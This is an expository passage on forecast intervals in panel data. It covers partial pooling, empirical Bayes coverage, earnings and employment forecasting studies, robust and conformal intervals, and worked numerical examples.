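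With clustering alone, the model's 90% intervals for series of 100 to 150 months covered the true response only about 45% of the time. The regression errors of neighbouring months overlap. At a horizon of 12 months, for example, the errors for January and February share 11 monthly shocks. The basic model treats these errors as independent and so overstates how much information the data contain. Clark and Huber correct for this by spreading the simulated responses further from their mean, to match a variance estimate that allows for the overlap.

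For series of 100 to 150 months, estimating this variance separately for each series worked almost as well as pooling it within clusters, with 94% coverage. The pooled responses were more accurate than separate ones, but their intervals were reliable only with a good estimate of the responses' variance.

Pooling helped less when all series were forced into a single group. When the model pooled every coefficient towards one common mean, the error for 500-month series was 24% to 60% higher than with separate regressions, compared with 5% to 7% higher with clusters. The artificial panels favoured clustering, however, because the series within each group were nearly alike and the groups were clearly different. In the 43 American price measures, the model found six or seven clusters, which broadly separated consumer prices, producer prices for finished and intermediate goods, and business surveys.

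### What each design assumes about how units differ

All of these methods learn about differences between units from the panel, but each allows for different patterns.

| Method | Assumed differences between units | Effect on an unusual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | Continuous, bell-shaped | Moves it towards the mean by the same fraction as any other unit |
| Tweedie's formula with a kernel estimate | Any shape, may depend on starting values | Moves it towards the nearest concentration of units |
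| Liu's mixture | Continuous but nearly any shape, may depend on starting values | The same, with a full predictive distribution |
| Spike-and-slab | One core value and some deviators | Leaves it mostly alone if it is far from the core |
| Clark and Huber's clusters | A few groups with similar members | Moves it towards its own cluster, or weakly towards the whole panel |

The more flexible methods need enough units to reveal the pattern. In the running example, the normal and spike-and-slab models imply the same variance for the workers' five-year averages and differ mainly in the tails. Out of 1,000 workers, about five would have averages more than $7,200 from the centre under the normal model and about 20 under the spike-and-slab model, so a forecaster could tell the two models apart with a panel of that size. In a panel of 50, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 1, so the choice between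 the models would depend largely on the forecaster's prior.

This choice hardly matters for a typical worker, because the interval is $13,300 wide under one model and $13,800 under the other, with almost the same centre. For the worker whose average is $7,200 from the group's, the two intervals are similar in width, but their centres are $2,300 apart.

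## How much do intervals change in real panels?

In the running example, knowing the group narrowed a worker's 90% interval by 4% when the forecaster knew the size of the shocks, and by about a quarter when the forecaster had to estimate it. Both figures assume five independent years and a correct model. Real records are often longer, earnings persist from year to year, and people differ in several ways at once. In their earnings study, Moon and colleagues measure interval widths directly by computing three forecasts for each person.

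### With and without the financial planner

The design comes from the example of a worker and a financial planner in Chamberlain and Hirano's 1999 article *Predictive Distributions Based on Longitudinal Earnings Data*. Moon and colleagues' main forecast is the planner's, which uses the whole panel and includes parameter uncertainty. The second forecast uses the same panel but fixes the parameters at their posterior means. The third is for a worker without a planner, who has only one earnings history.

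The data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics for 1968 to 1997. Moon and colleagues kept male heads of household aged 25 to 55 with positive earnings, and dropped the self-employed and records with extreme jumps. They then removed the part of log earnings predicted by calendar year, race, education, region and marital status, and forecast the rest. The width comparison uses 88 men with earnings in every year from 1971 to 1991, and bases the estimates on the first 20 years.

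In the model, a man's earnings have three parts: a straight line in years of experience, a persistent component that follows a first-order autoregression, and a shock that lasts a single year. The line, the persistence and the size of both kinds of shock can differ between men. In the table, core members share an experience line and deviators have their own, as in the spike-and-slab prior. Each figure is the average width of a 90% interval, divided by the width of the planner's interval.

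| Group and horizon | Whole panel, parameters fixed | Own history only |
|---|---|---|
| Core, one year ahead | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| Deviators, one year ahead | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| Core, five years ahead | above 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Deviators, five years ahead | 0.88 | 1.31 |

To convert these ratios into dollars, suppose the planner's forecast for next year is centred on $52,000 and the predictive distribution of log earnings is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The planner's interval then runs from $37,400 to $72,300. It would run from $38,400 to $70,400 with the parameters fixed, and from $32,800 to $82,400 using only the worker's own history.

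Parameter uncertainty thus adds 9% or 10% to the interval width at one year, and about 14% for deviators at five years. If widths were proportional to standard deviations, parameter uncertainty would account for 15% to 17% of the predictive variance at one year and 23% for deviators at five. We would expect this increase with the horizon when people's growth rates are uncertain.

These figures may be a little low because Moon and colleagues fixed the shock variances at their posterior means. As with five-year histories, this leaves out some of the uncertainty about the variance. For one worker with 20 independent years, a plug-in interval is only 2% narrower than the full interval if it uses the posterior mean, but 7% narrower if it uses the sample variance.

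The average effects of parameter uncertainty and of the panel differ little between core members and deviators, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Moon and colleagues expected parameter uncertainty to matter more for deviators and the panel to matter more for the core, because other people's data help less in estimating a deviator's experience line. But at one year, the panel helped deviators slightly more. Moon and colleagues suggest that the groups differ so little because the model cannot separate them sharply enough. Deviators also still benefit considerably from the other men's data, because nearly all 88 men appear to share the same persistence, which can be estimated much more precisely from the panel than from 20 years of one man's earnings.

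### How much of the 40% comes from the panel?

A gap of 40% is surprisingly large for men with 20-year records. The own-history interval is about 50% wider than the one with fixed parameters (1.40/0.92). In the independent-data calculations, with T = 20 and a vague prior, not knowing the mean and variance widened the interval by 8%, and adding a time trend raised this to 16%. The earnings model also requires estimating persistence and separating lasting shocks from temporary ones, which widens the interval further, but it is doubtful that these extra unknowns account for the whole difference.

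The remainder probably depends on the worker's prior beliefs. A Bayesian forecast from one history needs a prior, and this one cannot come from the panel. Moon and colleagues chose it to match the prior in their panel model. This prior allows for much more variety than the panel turned out to contain.

| | Prior for a worker alone | Estimate from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of earnings levels (in logs) | 0.49 | 0.22 among deviators |
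| Standard deviation of the yearly return to experience | 2.2 percentage points | 1.0 point among deviators |
| Persistence | 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.84 to 0.95 (90% interval for the core value) |

The prior puts a probability of about one third on persistence above 1, which makes the process explosive. Twenty years of data will rule out the most extreme of these values but leave a good deal of uncertainty.

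The prior for the shock variances can widen the intervals of steady earners. It has the same weight as about four extra observations of a shock with a standard deviation of 16%. Suppose there were only one kind of shock and we could observe 20 of a worker's shocks directly. If the shocks had a standard deviation of 10%, the prior would raise the estimated scale by 12%. With a standard deviation of 7%, the prior would raise the scale by 29%, and with 22%, it would lower the scale by 4%. In the real model, both kinds of shock are hidden, so the data constrain each variance less and the prior has more influence.

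The way the own-history ratio changes with the horizon also suggests that the shock variances contribute to the extra width. If uncertain growth and persistence caused most of it, the ratio should rise with the horizon, but it falls from 1.40 or 1.45 to about 1.30. Overestimating the temporary shock's variance would make the ratio fall, because the excess is the same at every horizon while the variance from lasting shocks accumulates. For example, if the two kinds of shock have equal variance and persistence is 0.9, an excess that widens the one-year interval by 40% widens the five-year interval by only 20%. The actual ratio falls less than this, so several causes may be at work. Underestimated persistence in the single histories could also contribute to the fall.

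The comparison is still fair. Learning how much people differ is one of the main purposes of a panel, and a worker who already knew the panel's distribution of parameters would be pooling without the planner. But the 40% gain applies to a worker with this rather vague prior, and one who knew more about other people to begin with would gain less.

The main text of the study reports no coverage rates, so we do not know whether the planner's 90% intervals contained 90% of later earnings or whether the own-history intervals were wider than necessary. It scores forecasts against actual outcomes only for different versions of the whole-panel model.

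### Which differences between earners matter?

Labour economists have long disagreed about whether earnings grow with experience at the same rate for everyone. Moon and colleagues compared their flexible model with one in which all men share the same persistence and the same line relating earnings to experience, and one in which each man has his own persistence and line. They also tested a version that kept the flexible coefficients but gave all men the same shock variances. They estimated each model on nine panels of 82 to 127 men, using 20 years of data from each panel to forecast the next year. The forecast years ran from 1988 for the first panel to 1996 for the last.

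| Version | Squared error compared with the flexible model | Log score compared with the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Same line and persistence for all | Similar in five panels, slightly better in four | Similar in six panels, slightly better in three |
| Separate line and persistence for each man | Worse in eight of nine | Clearly worse |
| Same shock variances for all | Worse in six of nine | Much worse |

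Treating the coefficients as identical was therefore safe when predicting next year's earnings, but treating the shocks as equally large was harmful. Unequal shock variances also mattered a great deal in Liu's panel of young firms.

These men were alike partly because Moon and colleagues selected only those who had worked without interruption for 21 years. The team also fitted the model to a broader panel of everyone with at least nine consecutive years of earnings, which covered more than 1,100 people in its largest year. In that panel, an estimated 99% of people were deviators for the experience line and 89% for persistence. The return to experience had a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points a year, compared with about one point among deviators in the smaller panel.

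Even so, the version that gave everyone the same coefficients predicted slightly better. Its root mean squared error was 1.4% lower, and the density it gave to the actual outcomes was about 0.7% higher per person. Across roughly 800 people, that advantage compounds to odds of about 270 to 1 in its favor.

A model can thus describe the differences between people correctly without forecasting next year any better, because a highly persistent shock and a permanent difference look much the same one year ahead. The estimated persistence was 0.97 with common coefficients, so 86% of a shock remains after five years, but 0.63 with individual coefficients, so only 10% remains. Five-year intervals from the two models could therefore differ considerably, and we cannot tell from one-year scores which to trust.

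### What wider intervals mean for saving

People with uncertain incomes have a reason to save more, and economists call this extra saving *precautionary saving*. Many models of lifetime saving assume that people know the parameters of their own earnings process and are uncertain only about future shocks. This assumption corresponds to the narrowest of the three intervals. Moon and colleagues conclude that what a model assumes people know matters a great deal.

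The effect on saving is larger than the widths suggest, because the precautionary motive is roughly proportional to the variance. For small risks, we can measure the motive by the certain loss of income that would change a household's saving by the same amount. This loss is about half the predictive variance times the coefficient of relative prudence, which is 4 for someone with a standard utility function and a risk aversion of 3. Suppose again that the planner's forecast has a standard deviation of 20% and the household lives on its earnings.

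| What the household knows | Relative width | Equivalent certain loss of income |
|---|---|---|
| Its own parameters | 0.92 | 6.8% |
| The whole panel | 1 | 8.0% |
| Only its own history | 1.40 | 15.7% |

On this calculation, moving from the planner's forecast to the worker's own nearly doubles the motive, whereas assuming known parameters reduces it by about 15%. The calculation covers a single year, and parameter uncertainty should matter more in a lifetime plan because an error in expected earnings growth lasts for the rest of a career. An error of half a percentage point a year makes forecast earnings about 10% too high or too low after 20 years.

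Real households may be more or less uncertain than these figures imply. Workers often know about a coming promotion or an employer in trouble, and most have some idea of what colleagues earn, so few are as uninformed as the worker without a planner. But the men in this sample never went a whole year without earnings, so the forecasts leave out much of the risk of unemployment, which is an important reason to save.

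### Late outbreaks and early ones

The histories of earners in a panel mostly cover the same years, but in an epidemic some places are weeks ahead of others, so forecasters can use nearly complete outbreaks to interpret new ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of economists applied this idea to active infections in a panel of countries and regions, and published new forecasts every week. In their model, the growth rate of infections fluctuates around a downward trend whose slope differs from place to place. The model partially pools these slopes.

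There was some evidence that pooling made forecasts for late outbreaks more accurate by drawing on early ones, but the gain was modest. Both shocks and parameter uncertainty made the intervals wide, especially before and around the peak. The one-week-ahead intervals covered close to the stated share of outcomes.

An example shows why the period before the peak is difficult to forecast. Suppose infections are growing by 10% a day (in logs) and the growth rate falls by a constant amount each day, but we do not know whether the growth rate will reach zero in 15 days or 25.

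| | Zero growth after 15 days | Zero growth after 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Infections after one week, compared with today | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Infections after four weeks | 1.2 times | 3.4 times |
| Infections at the peak | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |

After one week the two forecasts differ by only 7%, but after four weeks one is nearly three times the other. Early in an outbreak, the location's own data provide little information about the slope, so knowing the slopes of earlier outbreaks should help most then. After the peak, the location's data provide much more. The good coverage at one week is a weak test of the slope, the parameter that matters most at longer horizons, so it is encouraging mainly for short forecasts.

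### States, countries and consumption sectors

In a study published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in June 2026, Müller and Watson offer a broader test with three sets of monthly series: employment in American states, industrial production in 16 European countries, and prices in 17 sectors of American consumer spending. These series are much longer than the earnings histories, so each one already provides a lot of information about its own parameters.

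Müller and Watson start from a separate autoregression for each series, which predicts growth from the previous 12 months, and add one feature at a time. Their benchmark is an ordinary least squares version that assumes normal errors and treats the estimated parameters as exact. For employment, they repeatedly estimate the models on data available at the time and forecast average growth over the next one, three and six months, from December 1999 to June 2019.

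The possible gain from pooling here is small at one month and larger for averages over several months, where errors in the coefficients accumulate. Each regression has 13 coefficients, one for the constant and 12 for the lags. From the earlier formula, estimating them adds about 13σ²/T to the average one-month variance. This widens a normal interval by about 5% at the start of the forecasts, with roughly 120 months of employment data, and by about 2% at the end, with about 350 months.

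We can judge intervals by the quantile losses at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The *quantile loss* at the 5th percentile is the gap between the outcome and the forecast percentile, multiplied by 0.05 when the outcome is above the forecast percentile and by 0.95 when it is below. At the 95th, the weights are reversed. Adding the two losses and multiplying by 20 gives the interval score of the 90% interval. The next table uses results that Müller and Watson presented in May 2025 for 50 states. Each pair of figures shows the losses at the 5th and 95th percentiles relative to the benchmark, and lower is better. The relative interval score lies between the two figures.

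| Series and horizon | Separate Bayesian models | Pooled parameters | Pooled, with outliers and changing volatility | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.92 |
| Employment, 6 months | 1.08, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.90 |
| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.91 |
| Industrial production, 6 months | 1.00, 1.02 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.94, 0.94 |
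| Inflation, 1 month | 1.01, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.83, 0.85 |
| Inflation, 6 months | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.02 | 0.95, 1.02 | 0.86, 0.88 |

Comparing the separate and pooled models isolates what the other series contribute to the estimates. Both use priors, but the separate models pull coefficients towards fixed values, while the pooled model pulls them towards common values learned from the panel. At one month, pooling improved the employment and inflation scores by only 1% or 2%, about as little as the coefficient calculation suggests.

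The large gain is for employment six months ahead, where pooling cut the loss at the 5th percentile by 18% but did not reduce it at the 95th. The lower end of an employment forecast matters most in recessions. The forecast period contains only two national recessions, and each hit most states together, so the 50 states provide far fewer than 50 independent tests of this result.

For inflation, pooling raised the root mean squared error of the six-month point forecasts by about 4% compared with the separate models. The sectors range from energy to housing, and their prices may behave too differently for a single set of typical coefficients to help.

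Letting volatility vary over time improved the inflation intervals much more than pooling did. Allowing for heavy tails alone raised the one-month losses to about 1.05 times the benchmark, but also letting the size of the shocks vary over time reduced them to about 0.9. An interval with a constant width is too wide in calm years and too narrow in turbulent ones, and better coefficient estimates cannot correct that. However, Müller and Watson had already pooled the parameters when they added time-varying volatility, so the table does not show how well it would work in separate models.

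The full model also lets coefficients drift over time and adds *common factors*, movements shared by many series. Pooling parameters helps the forecaster learn how employment in Ohio usually behaves, while a common factor uses recent changes in other states to predict Ohio's employment next month. A common factor can therefore reduce part of the shock uncertainty in a separate model, which pooling the parameters alone cannot do. For one-month employment forecasts, adding the factors lowered the loss at the 5th percentile from 0.95 to 0.91 and the root mean squared error from 0.93 to 0.90, both relative to the benchmark.

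In a later presentation (September 2025), Müller and Watson added the District of Columbia, for 51 employment series. They concluded that pooling and common factors improved the forecasts, whereas the other features helped the predicted percentiles much more than the point forecasts. The quantile losses combine interval width with a penalty for misses, so we cannot tell from them whether the better intervals were narrower or covered more outcomes. Müller and Watson also list as an open question why the models predict so little of the variation in these series.

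## Do pooled intervals cover as often as they claim?

Pooled 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes on average across a panel if the model describes the group correctly. Coverage is higher for workers close to the group mean and lower for unusual ones, because pooling moves every forecast towards that mean. The difference is small for next year's earnings but large for a worker's long-run earnings level.

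### Typical and unusual workers

Take a worker in the running example whose true level is a distance d above the group mean, m, and suppose the forecaster knows m and τ². The forecast lies halfway between m and the worker's five-year average, so it is too low by d/2 on average. The rest of the forecast error consists of next year's shock, with variance 1, and half of the sampling error in the five-year average, with variance (1/2)² × 0.2 = 0.05. The error therefore has mean d/2 and variance 1.05. The interval assumes mean zero and variance 1.1, which makes its half-width 1.725, so its unit-level coverage is

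Φ[(1.725 − d/2)/√1.05] − Φ[(−1.725 − d/2)/√1.05]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a worker at the group mean, the interval allows for more variance than the error has, so coverage is 91%. The table gives coverage at other distances from the mean, both for this interval and for 90% intervals for the worker's average earnings over the next 20 years and true level, μ_i. The last column is for complete pooling and the others are for partial pooling.

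| Worker's true level | Next year's earnings | 20-year average | True level μ_i | Next year's earnings, complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the group mean | 91% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| τ away ($1,800) | 90% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| 2τ away ($3,600) | 88% | 73% | 63% | 77% |
| 3τ away ($5,400) | 84% | 46% | 25% | 62% |
| Average over all workers | 90% | 90% | 90% | 87% |

About 5% of workers are more than 2τ from the mean, and 0.3% are more than 3τ from it.

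At 2τ, partial pooling biases the forecast by about $1,800 at any horizon. This has little effect on coverage for next year's earnings, because that interval extends $6,900 on either side of its centre, mostly to allow for the shock. The interval for μ_i extends only $2,100 on either side, and the bias is most of that distance. The allowance for shocks therefore protects coverage against pooling errors, but much of this protection is lost when forecasting a 20-year average, because the yearly shocks largely cancel.

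A forecaster who pools completely and ignores τ² uses the interval m ± 1.645, which covers 87% of outcomes on average and 77% at 2τ. In practice, this forecaster might estimate the shock variance from the spread of all earnings around the common mean and get 1.2 instead of 1. The wider interval restores average coverage to 90%, but coverage at 2τ rises only to 81%. Average coverage can therefore be correct even when the model leaves out differences between workers.

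A longer history reduces the bias because the worker's own average gets more weight. For a worker 2τ from the mean, the partially pooled forecast covers 84% of outcomes after one year of data, 88% after five and 90% after 20.

Nobody can observe a worker's true level, so we could instead group workers by their five-year averages. If the model is right, the pooled interval covers 90% of outcomes among workers with the same average, however unusual that average is. Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, calls this property conditional coverage. Intervals without pooling cover 90% of outcomes at every true level, but only about 86% among workers whose five-year average is $5,000 from the group's. Their coverage is lower there because many workers with extreme averages are fairly ordinary people who had a lucky or unlucky run.

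### The price of exact coverage for every unit

A forecaster can use information about the group and still keep unit-level coverage exact. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) does this for unit means by building intervals from tests. A 90% interval contains every value of μ_i that a test with a 10% error rate does not reject. The usual test rejects a value if the unit's average falls in the top or bottom 5% of its distribution under that value.

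The two tails don't have to be equal. To test a value above the group mean, Yu and Hoff put most of the 10% in the lower tail, where the unit's average is more likely to fall. The test then readily rejects a high value if the unit's average is closer to the group mean. Each test still rejects a true value 10% of the time, so the interval has exactly 90% coverage for every true mean. The interval is narrower than usual when the unit's average is near the group mean and wider when it is far away. Coverage stays exact only if the split between the tails depends solely on data from other units.

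When the sampling variance is known, a method with 95% coverage for each unit can shorten the usual interval by at most 15% on average, even if the method happens to be ideal for the true values. This follows from a result by the statistician John Pratt, which Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) cite in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*. For 90% intervals the limit is about 19%, whereas partial pooling shortens the interval for μ_i by 29% in the running example.

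Intervals have more room for improvement when the variances are unknown. Yu and Hoff tested their method with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. They treated each county's estimated mean and variance as the true values and simulated 10,000 data sets for the 82 counties with at least two homes in the data.

| 95% interval for a county's mean | Average width | Coverage in individual counties |
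|---|---|---|
| County's own data only | 2.28 | 95% |
| Yu and Hoff's method | 1.60 | 95% |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.61 | 91% to 98% |

The exact method performed so well partly because some counties had very few homes. In a county with two homes, the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution is 12.7 and the 95th is 6.3, so putting the whole error allowance in one tail halves the interval's length on that side.

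Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, extends the idea to forecasts. Given the average of a worker's earnings over the five observed years and next year, next year's earnings are normally distributed around that average with variance 5/6, whatever the worker's true level. A forecaster can therefore choose any set of values with 90% probability for each possible six-year average, and unit-level coverage will be exactly 90%. Hoff uses the prior to choose the sets with the smallest expected width. A wrong prior makes the sets wider but does not change their coverage.

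Partial pooling shortens the interval for next year's earnings by only 4% when σ is known, and no other method with 90% average coverage has a smaller average width. An interval with exactly 90% coverage for each unit also has 90% average coverage, so it cannot reduce the average width by more than 4% either.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that average coverage is the natural standard for anyone who already uses pooled estimates, which are more accurate on average but worse for some units. In the running example, pooling increases the expected squared error for workers whose true level is more than about $3,100 from the group mean. Armstrong and colleagues find that their intervals cover less often than claimed for nearly the same units that get worse point estimates. Yu and Hoff had earlier questioned how useful average coverage is to someone interested in one particular group. A bank with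 thousands of borrowers can reasonably rely on the average, but it is less useful to a worker planning for retirement, who has only one outcome.

A forecaster worried about undercoverage for a visible group, such as workers in one occupation, has a simpler remedy. Armstrong and colleagues recommend including the characteristic that defines the group in the model, so that each estimate moves towards the average for similar units. Their intervals then have the stated average coverage within each such group.

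### Treating the group as known

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows m and τ². Empirical Bayes treats estimates of both as exact, which makes its intervals too narrow. In the 26% of five-worker panels where the simplest estimate of τ² is zero, the interval for every worker's true level shrinks to a single point, so coverage across repeated panels cannot exceed 74%. With ten workers, this still happens in 12% of panels. Intervals for next year's earnings lose much less coverage, because they still allow for the shock.

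In 1983 the statistician Carl Morris proposed a correction for the uncertainty about τ². If w is the weight on the unit's own average, the correction adds

2(1 − w)²(ȳ_i − m)² / (N − 2)

to the posterior variance of μ_i. The addition is largest for unusual units. In a panel of ten workers with w = 1/2, consider one whose average is $4,000 from the group's. The correction widens the interval for this worker's true level by 27% and the interval for next year's earnings by 3%. In a panel of 100, the increases are 2.5% and 0.2%.

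Sen, Hirose and Lahiri (2025), in *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, review later corrections to the interval David Cox introduced in 1975. Cox's interval has a coverage error of order 1/N. Two newer intervals have an error of order N^(−3/2), so making the panel four times as large cuts their error to an eighth, compared with a quarter for Cox's interval. One uses an adjusted estimate of τ² and is always narrower than the interval without pooling. The other also includes the uncertainty about the group mean.

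Sen and colleagues show that if a fully Bayesian forecaster chooses a suitable matching prior for τ², the posterior probability inside these corrected intervals is also close to the stated level, on average over data sets. An earlier matching prior, from 2000, had the related goal of making posterior percentiles accurate. For units with equal sampling variances, it is proportional to τ²/(τ² + σ²/T), which is zero at τ² = 0 and so discourages complete pooling. The resulting posterior is usable with four or more units.

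### When the group is not normal

More units reduce uncertainty about m and τ², but they don't correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution of true levels. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, such an error lowers the average coverage of a 95% empirical Bayes interval for μ_i to 74%, and that of a 90% interval to 63%.

In the worst case, the workers' records are so noisy that they get almost no weight, and every worker's interval is m ± 1.645τ. Suppose that 37% of workers have true levels just outside this range and the rest are exactly at m. The between-unit variance is then 0.37 × (1.645τ)², which equals τ², so the interval misses 37% of workers even though the forecaster has estimated the variance correctly.

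Such large errors require very strong pooling. As a rule of thumb, Armstrong and colleagues find that average coverage is less than five percentage points too low if the unit's own estimate has a weight of at least 0.3. In the running example the weight is 0.5, and even the least favourable distribution lowers average coverage for μ_i only to 89%. That distribution places about a fifth of workers just over 2τ from the mean and the rest at the mean. For next year's earnings, no distribution with the same mean and variance lowers average coverage by as much as a tenth of a percentage point.

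To guard against the worst case, Armstrong and colleagues keep the pooled estimate but widen the interval around it:

1. Express the bias from pooling in units of the estimate's standard error, b. For a given half-width χ, also in standard errors, the interval misses with probability Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b).
2. Estimate the average of b² from the panel. It equals σ²/(Tτ²), which is 1 in the running example.
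3. Find the distribution of b with this average square that produces the most misses.
4. Choose χ so that even this distribution gives only 10% misses.

In the running example, the resulting interval for μ_i is about 3% wider than the normal one. The standard version of the method also estimates the kurtosis of the true levels, a measure of how heavy their tails are. This rules out some of the extreme distributions and narrows the interval. The method assumes that how much units differ is unrelated to how noisy their data are, but Armstrong and colleagues also offer a version without this assumption.

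The robust intervals were tested on artificial panels with 24 combinations of shape and noise level. With 100 units and ten periods, the average coverage of ordinary 95% empirical Bayes intervals fell as low as 79%. The robust intervals' average coverage never fell below 92%, but they were about 27% wider on average. When the yearly shocks were strongly skewed, the robust intervals' lowest coverage was 88%, because ten observations per unit were then too few for the averages to be close to normal.

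Xie instead estimates the whole distribution of true levels from the panel and uses the resulting posterior percentiles. As the panel grows, average coverage and coverage among units with the same record both approach the stated level. The robust method guarantees only that average coverage is at least the stated level, so its intervals are often wider than necessary.

The coverage error of Xie's intervals shrinks only logarithmically with the number of units, N, and Xie proves that no other method can achieve a faster rate for coverage among units with the same record. An error proportional to 1/log N, for example, only halves when N rises from 100 to 10,000. Posterior means avoid this problem because of Tweedie's formula, but a percentile depends on exactly how much probability lies on each side of a point, which noise in the data makes hard to estimate. In simulations, Xie's intervals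 still stayed close to their stated coverage, even in small samples. Ordinary empirical Bayes intervals were typically the narrowest but could fall well short of their stated coverage.

### Aiming at the average

If average coverage is the goal, a forecaster can choose the intervals for all units together. Suppose half of all workers have steady earnings and half have volatile earnings, with predictive standard deviations of $2,000 and $6,000. The table compares three sets of normal intervals that all have 90% average coverage.

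| Rule | Steady workers: width and coverage | Volatile workers: width and coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for each worker | $6,600, 90% | $19,700, 90% | $13,200 |
| Smallest average width | $8,200, 96% | $16,900, 84% | $12,500 |
| Same width for everyone | $15,400, almost 100% | $15,400, 80% | $15,400 |

To minimise the average width, the forecaster includes an outcome in a worker's interval whenever its predictive density is above a threshold that is the same for all workers. An extra $100 of width then adds the same probability at the end of every interval. If each worker's interval has 90% coverage instead, the last $100 adds three times as much probability for a steady worker as for a volatile one, so moving width from volatile workers to steady ones raises average coverage without changing the average width.

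Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2021), in *Forecasting with a Panel Tobit Model*, use this rule to forecast charge-off rates at small American banks. The charge-off rate is the share of loans that a bank has given up on collecting. A Tobit model suits such data because the rate cannot be negative and is often exactly zero. A forecast may therefore consist of zero and a separate interval of positive rates, so the paper calls it a set.

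Liu and colleagues prove that the share of outcomes inside these sets converges to the intended average as the number of banks grows. They also tested the method on more than 100 panels with ten time periods each. The sets still varied in length across banks, but less than when each bank had its own coverage target. Aiming at the average improved both coverage and average length. As in the panels of earners and young firms, allowing for unequal shock variances was important for good forecasts.

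The intervals are narrower because they cover the most volatile units less than 90% of the time, even if the model is exactly right. A regulator who monitors hundreds of banks may accept this, but it is unattractive to someone who depends on one volatile bank. The interval score also favours separate targets, since Xie shows that the score is best on average when each unit's interval runs between fixed percentiles of its posterior.

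### Learning the width from past misses

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from the size of actual forecast errors, without assuming that the shocks follow a particular distribution. Suppose 99 workers have reported this year's earnings, and the forecaster ranks their forecast errors by size. The forecaster uses the 90th smallest error as the half-width of the interval for a 100th worker. If this worker's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, the interval has exactly a 90% chance of covering the outcome.

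The method can also use a Bayesian model, and Hoff shows that ranking outcomes by their posterior predictive density works best. The resulting sets keep their coverage even when the model is poor, and a good model makes them smaller than those of other methods with the same coverage.

In a panel, the guarantee holds for a worker chosen at random, so it concerns average coverage across workers. If the forecaster ranks errors in dollars, every worker's interval has the same width, as in the last row of the table. Intervals for volatile workers then have only 80% coverage, and those for steady workers are more than twice as wide as they need to be.

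Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, try to adapt the intervals to one target unit. Their method is for panels in which the outcomes of other units arrive first. For example, returns from the American stock market are available before trading starts in Tokyo. In each period, the forecaster takes the following steps:

1. Compare the past values of each unit's predictors with the target's, and give more weight to the forecast errors of similar units.
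2. Use a weighted percentile of this period's errors as the half-width. To begin with, this is the 90th percentile for a 90% interval.
3. If the target's outcome becomes available, adjust the percentile for the next period, upwards after a miss and downwards after a hit.

A miss raises the percentile nine times as far as a hit lowers it, so the adjustments balance when one outcome in ten is a miss. If a long run of misses would push the percentile so high that the interval became infinite, the forecaster instead uses the largest error among the other units.

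The data cannot show whether the other units are a good guide to the target. Tu and Giesecke construct two panels that look identical until the forecast, yet the interval never misses in one and misses half the time in the other. Any guarantee for the next outcome therefore needs an assumption about how similar the units are. The long-run guarantee requires feedback from the target, and outcomes must go missing at random.

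The method's average coverage was at or above the target level on artificial data and on four real panels from finance, retail and electricity. It also had the highest coverage for the worst-covered units in every panel. Weighting similar units helped most when outcomes for the unit being predicted were rarely available, and adjusting the percentile became more useful as more of those outcomes became available.

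### Coverage in simulations, tourism and surveys

Pooled intervals can also cover too often. Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, simulated related series at three levels, such as regions that add up to a national total. They compared partial pooling with separate Bayesian models, forecasting one to five periods ahead. They deliberately used the wrong model, a form of exponential smoothing that ignored correlations between the series. The *energy score* in the table measures the quality of the whole predictive distribution across all series.

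| Observations per series | Coverage of 95% intervals, separate models | Coverage, partial pooling | Improvement in energy score from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4% | 97.3% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 97.7% | 97.5% | 0.5% |

Pooling brought coverage slightly closer to 95% and improved the forecasts most when the series were short. Coverage was probably too high mainly because of the model's error distribution, not pooling. The model assumed that errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal errors in the simulated data. If we fit a Laplace distribution to a large sample of normal errors by maximum likelihood, its 95% interval covers 98.3% of them.

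With Australian tourism data and 96 months of history, the intervals from separate models and from pooling both covered 95.4% of outcomes overall. For the national total, coverage was 94.7% with separate models and 94.3% with pooling. Pooling improved the energy score by less than 1%.

Nugteren and colleagues found a much larger effect from a standard adjustment that makes regional forecasts add up to the national one. It lowered coverage for the national total to 88% with separate models and 80% with pooled ones. Overall coverage stayed within about a percentage point of 95%, so the average again hid poor intervals for an important series.

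*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) reports the opposite problem in a Korean survey of media use. Kim estimated the share of people who use services such as YouTube in 14 groups defined by age and sex. The 95% intervals from partial pooling contained the full survey's figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% of the time with 800. Kim had predicted, in a preregistration, that coverage would be worst in the smallest samples.

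With more data, the average error on the six services with data in all survey years fell from 8.8 to 3.0 percentage points. But a larger sample narrows the intervals without removing errors that come from the model. If the model's assumptions about age make an estimate two points too high, a 95% interval covers the truth 92% of the time when the standard error is four points, but only 73% when it is 1.5 points. Clark and Huber's intervals from clustering alone were also too narrow, with coverage of only about 45%.

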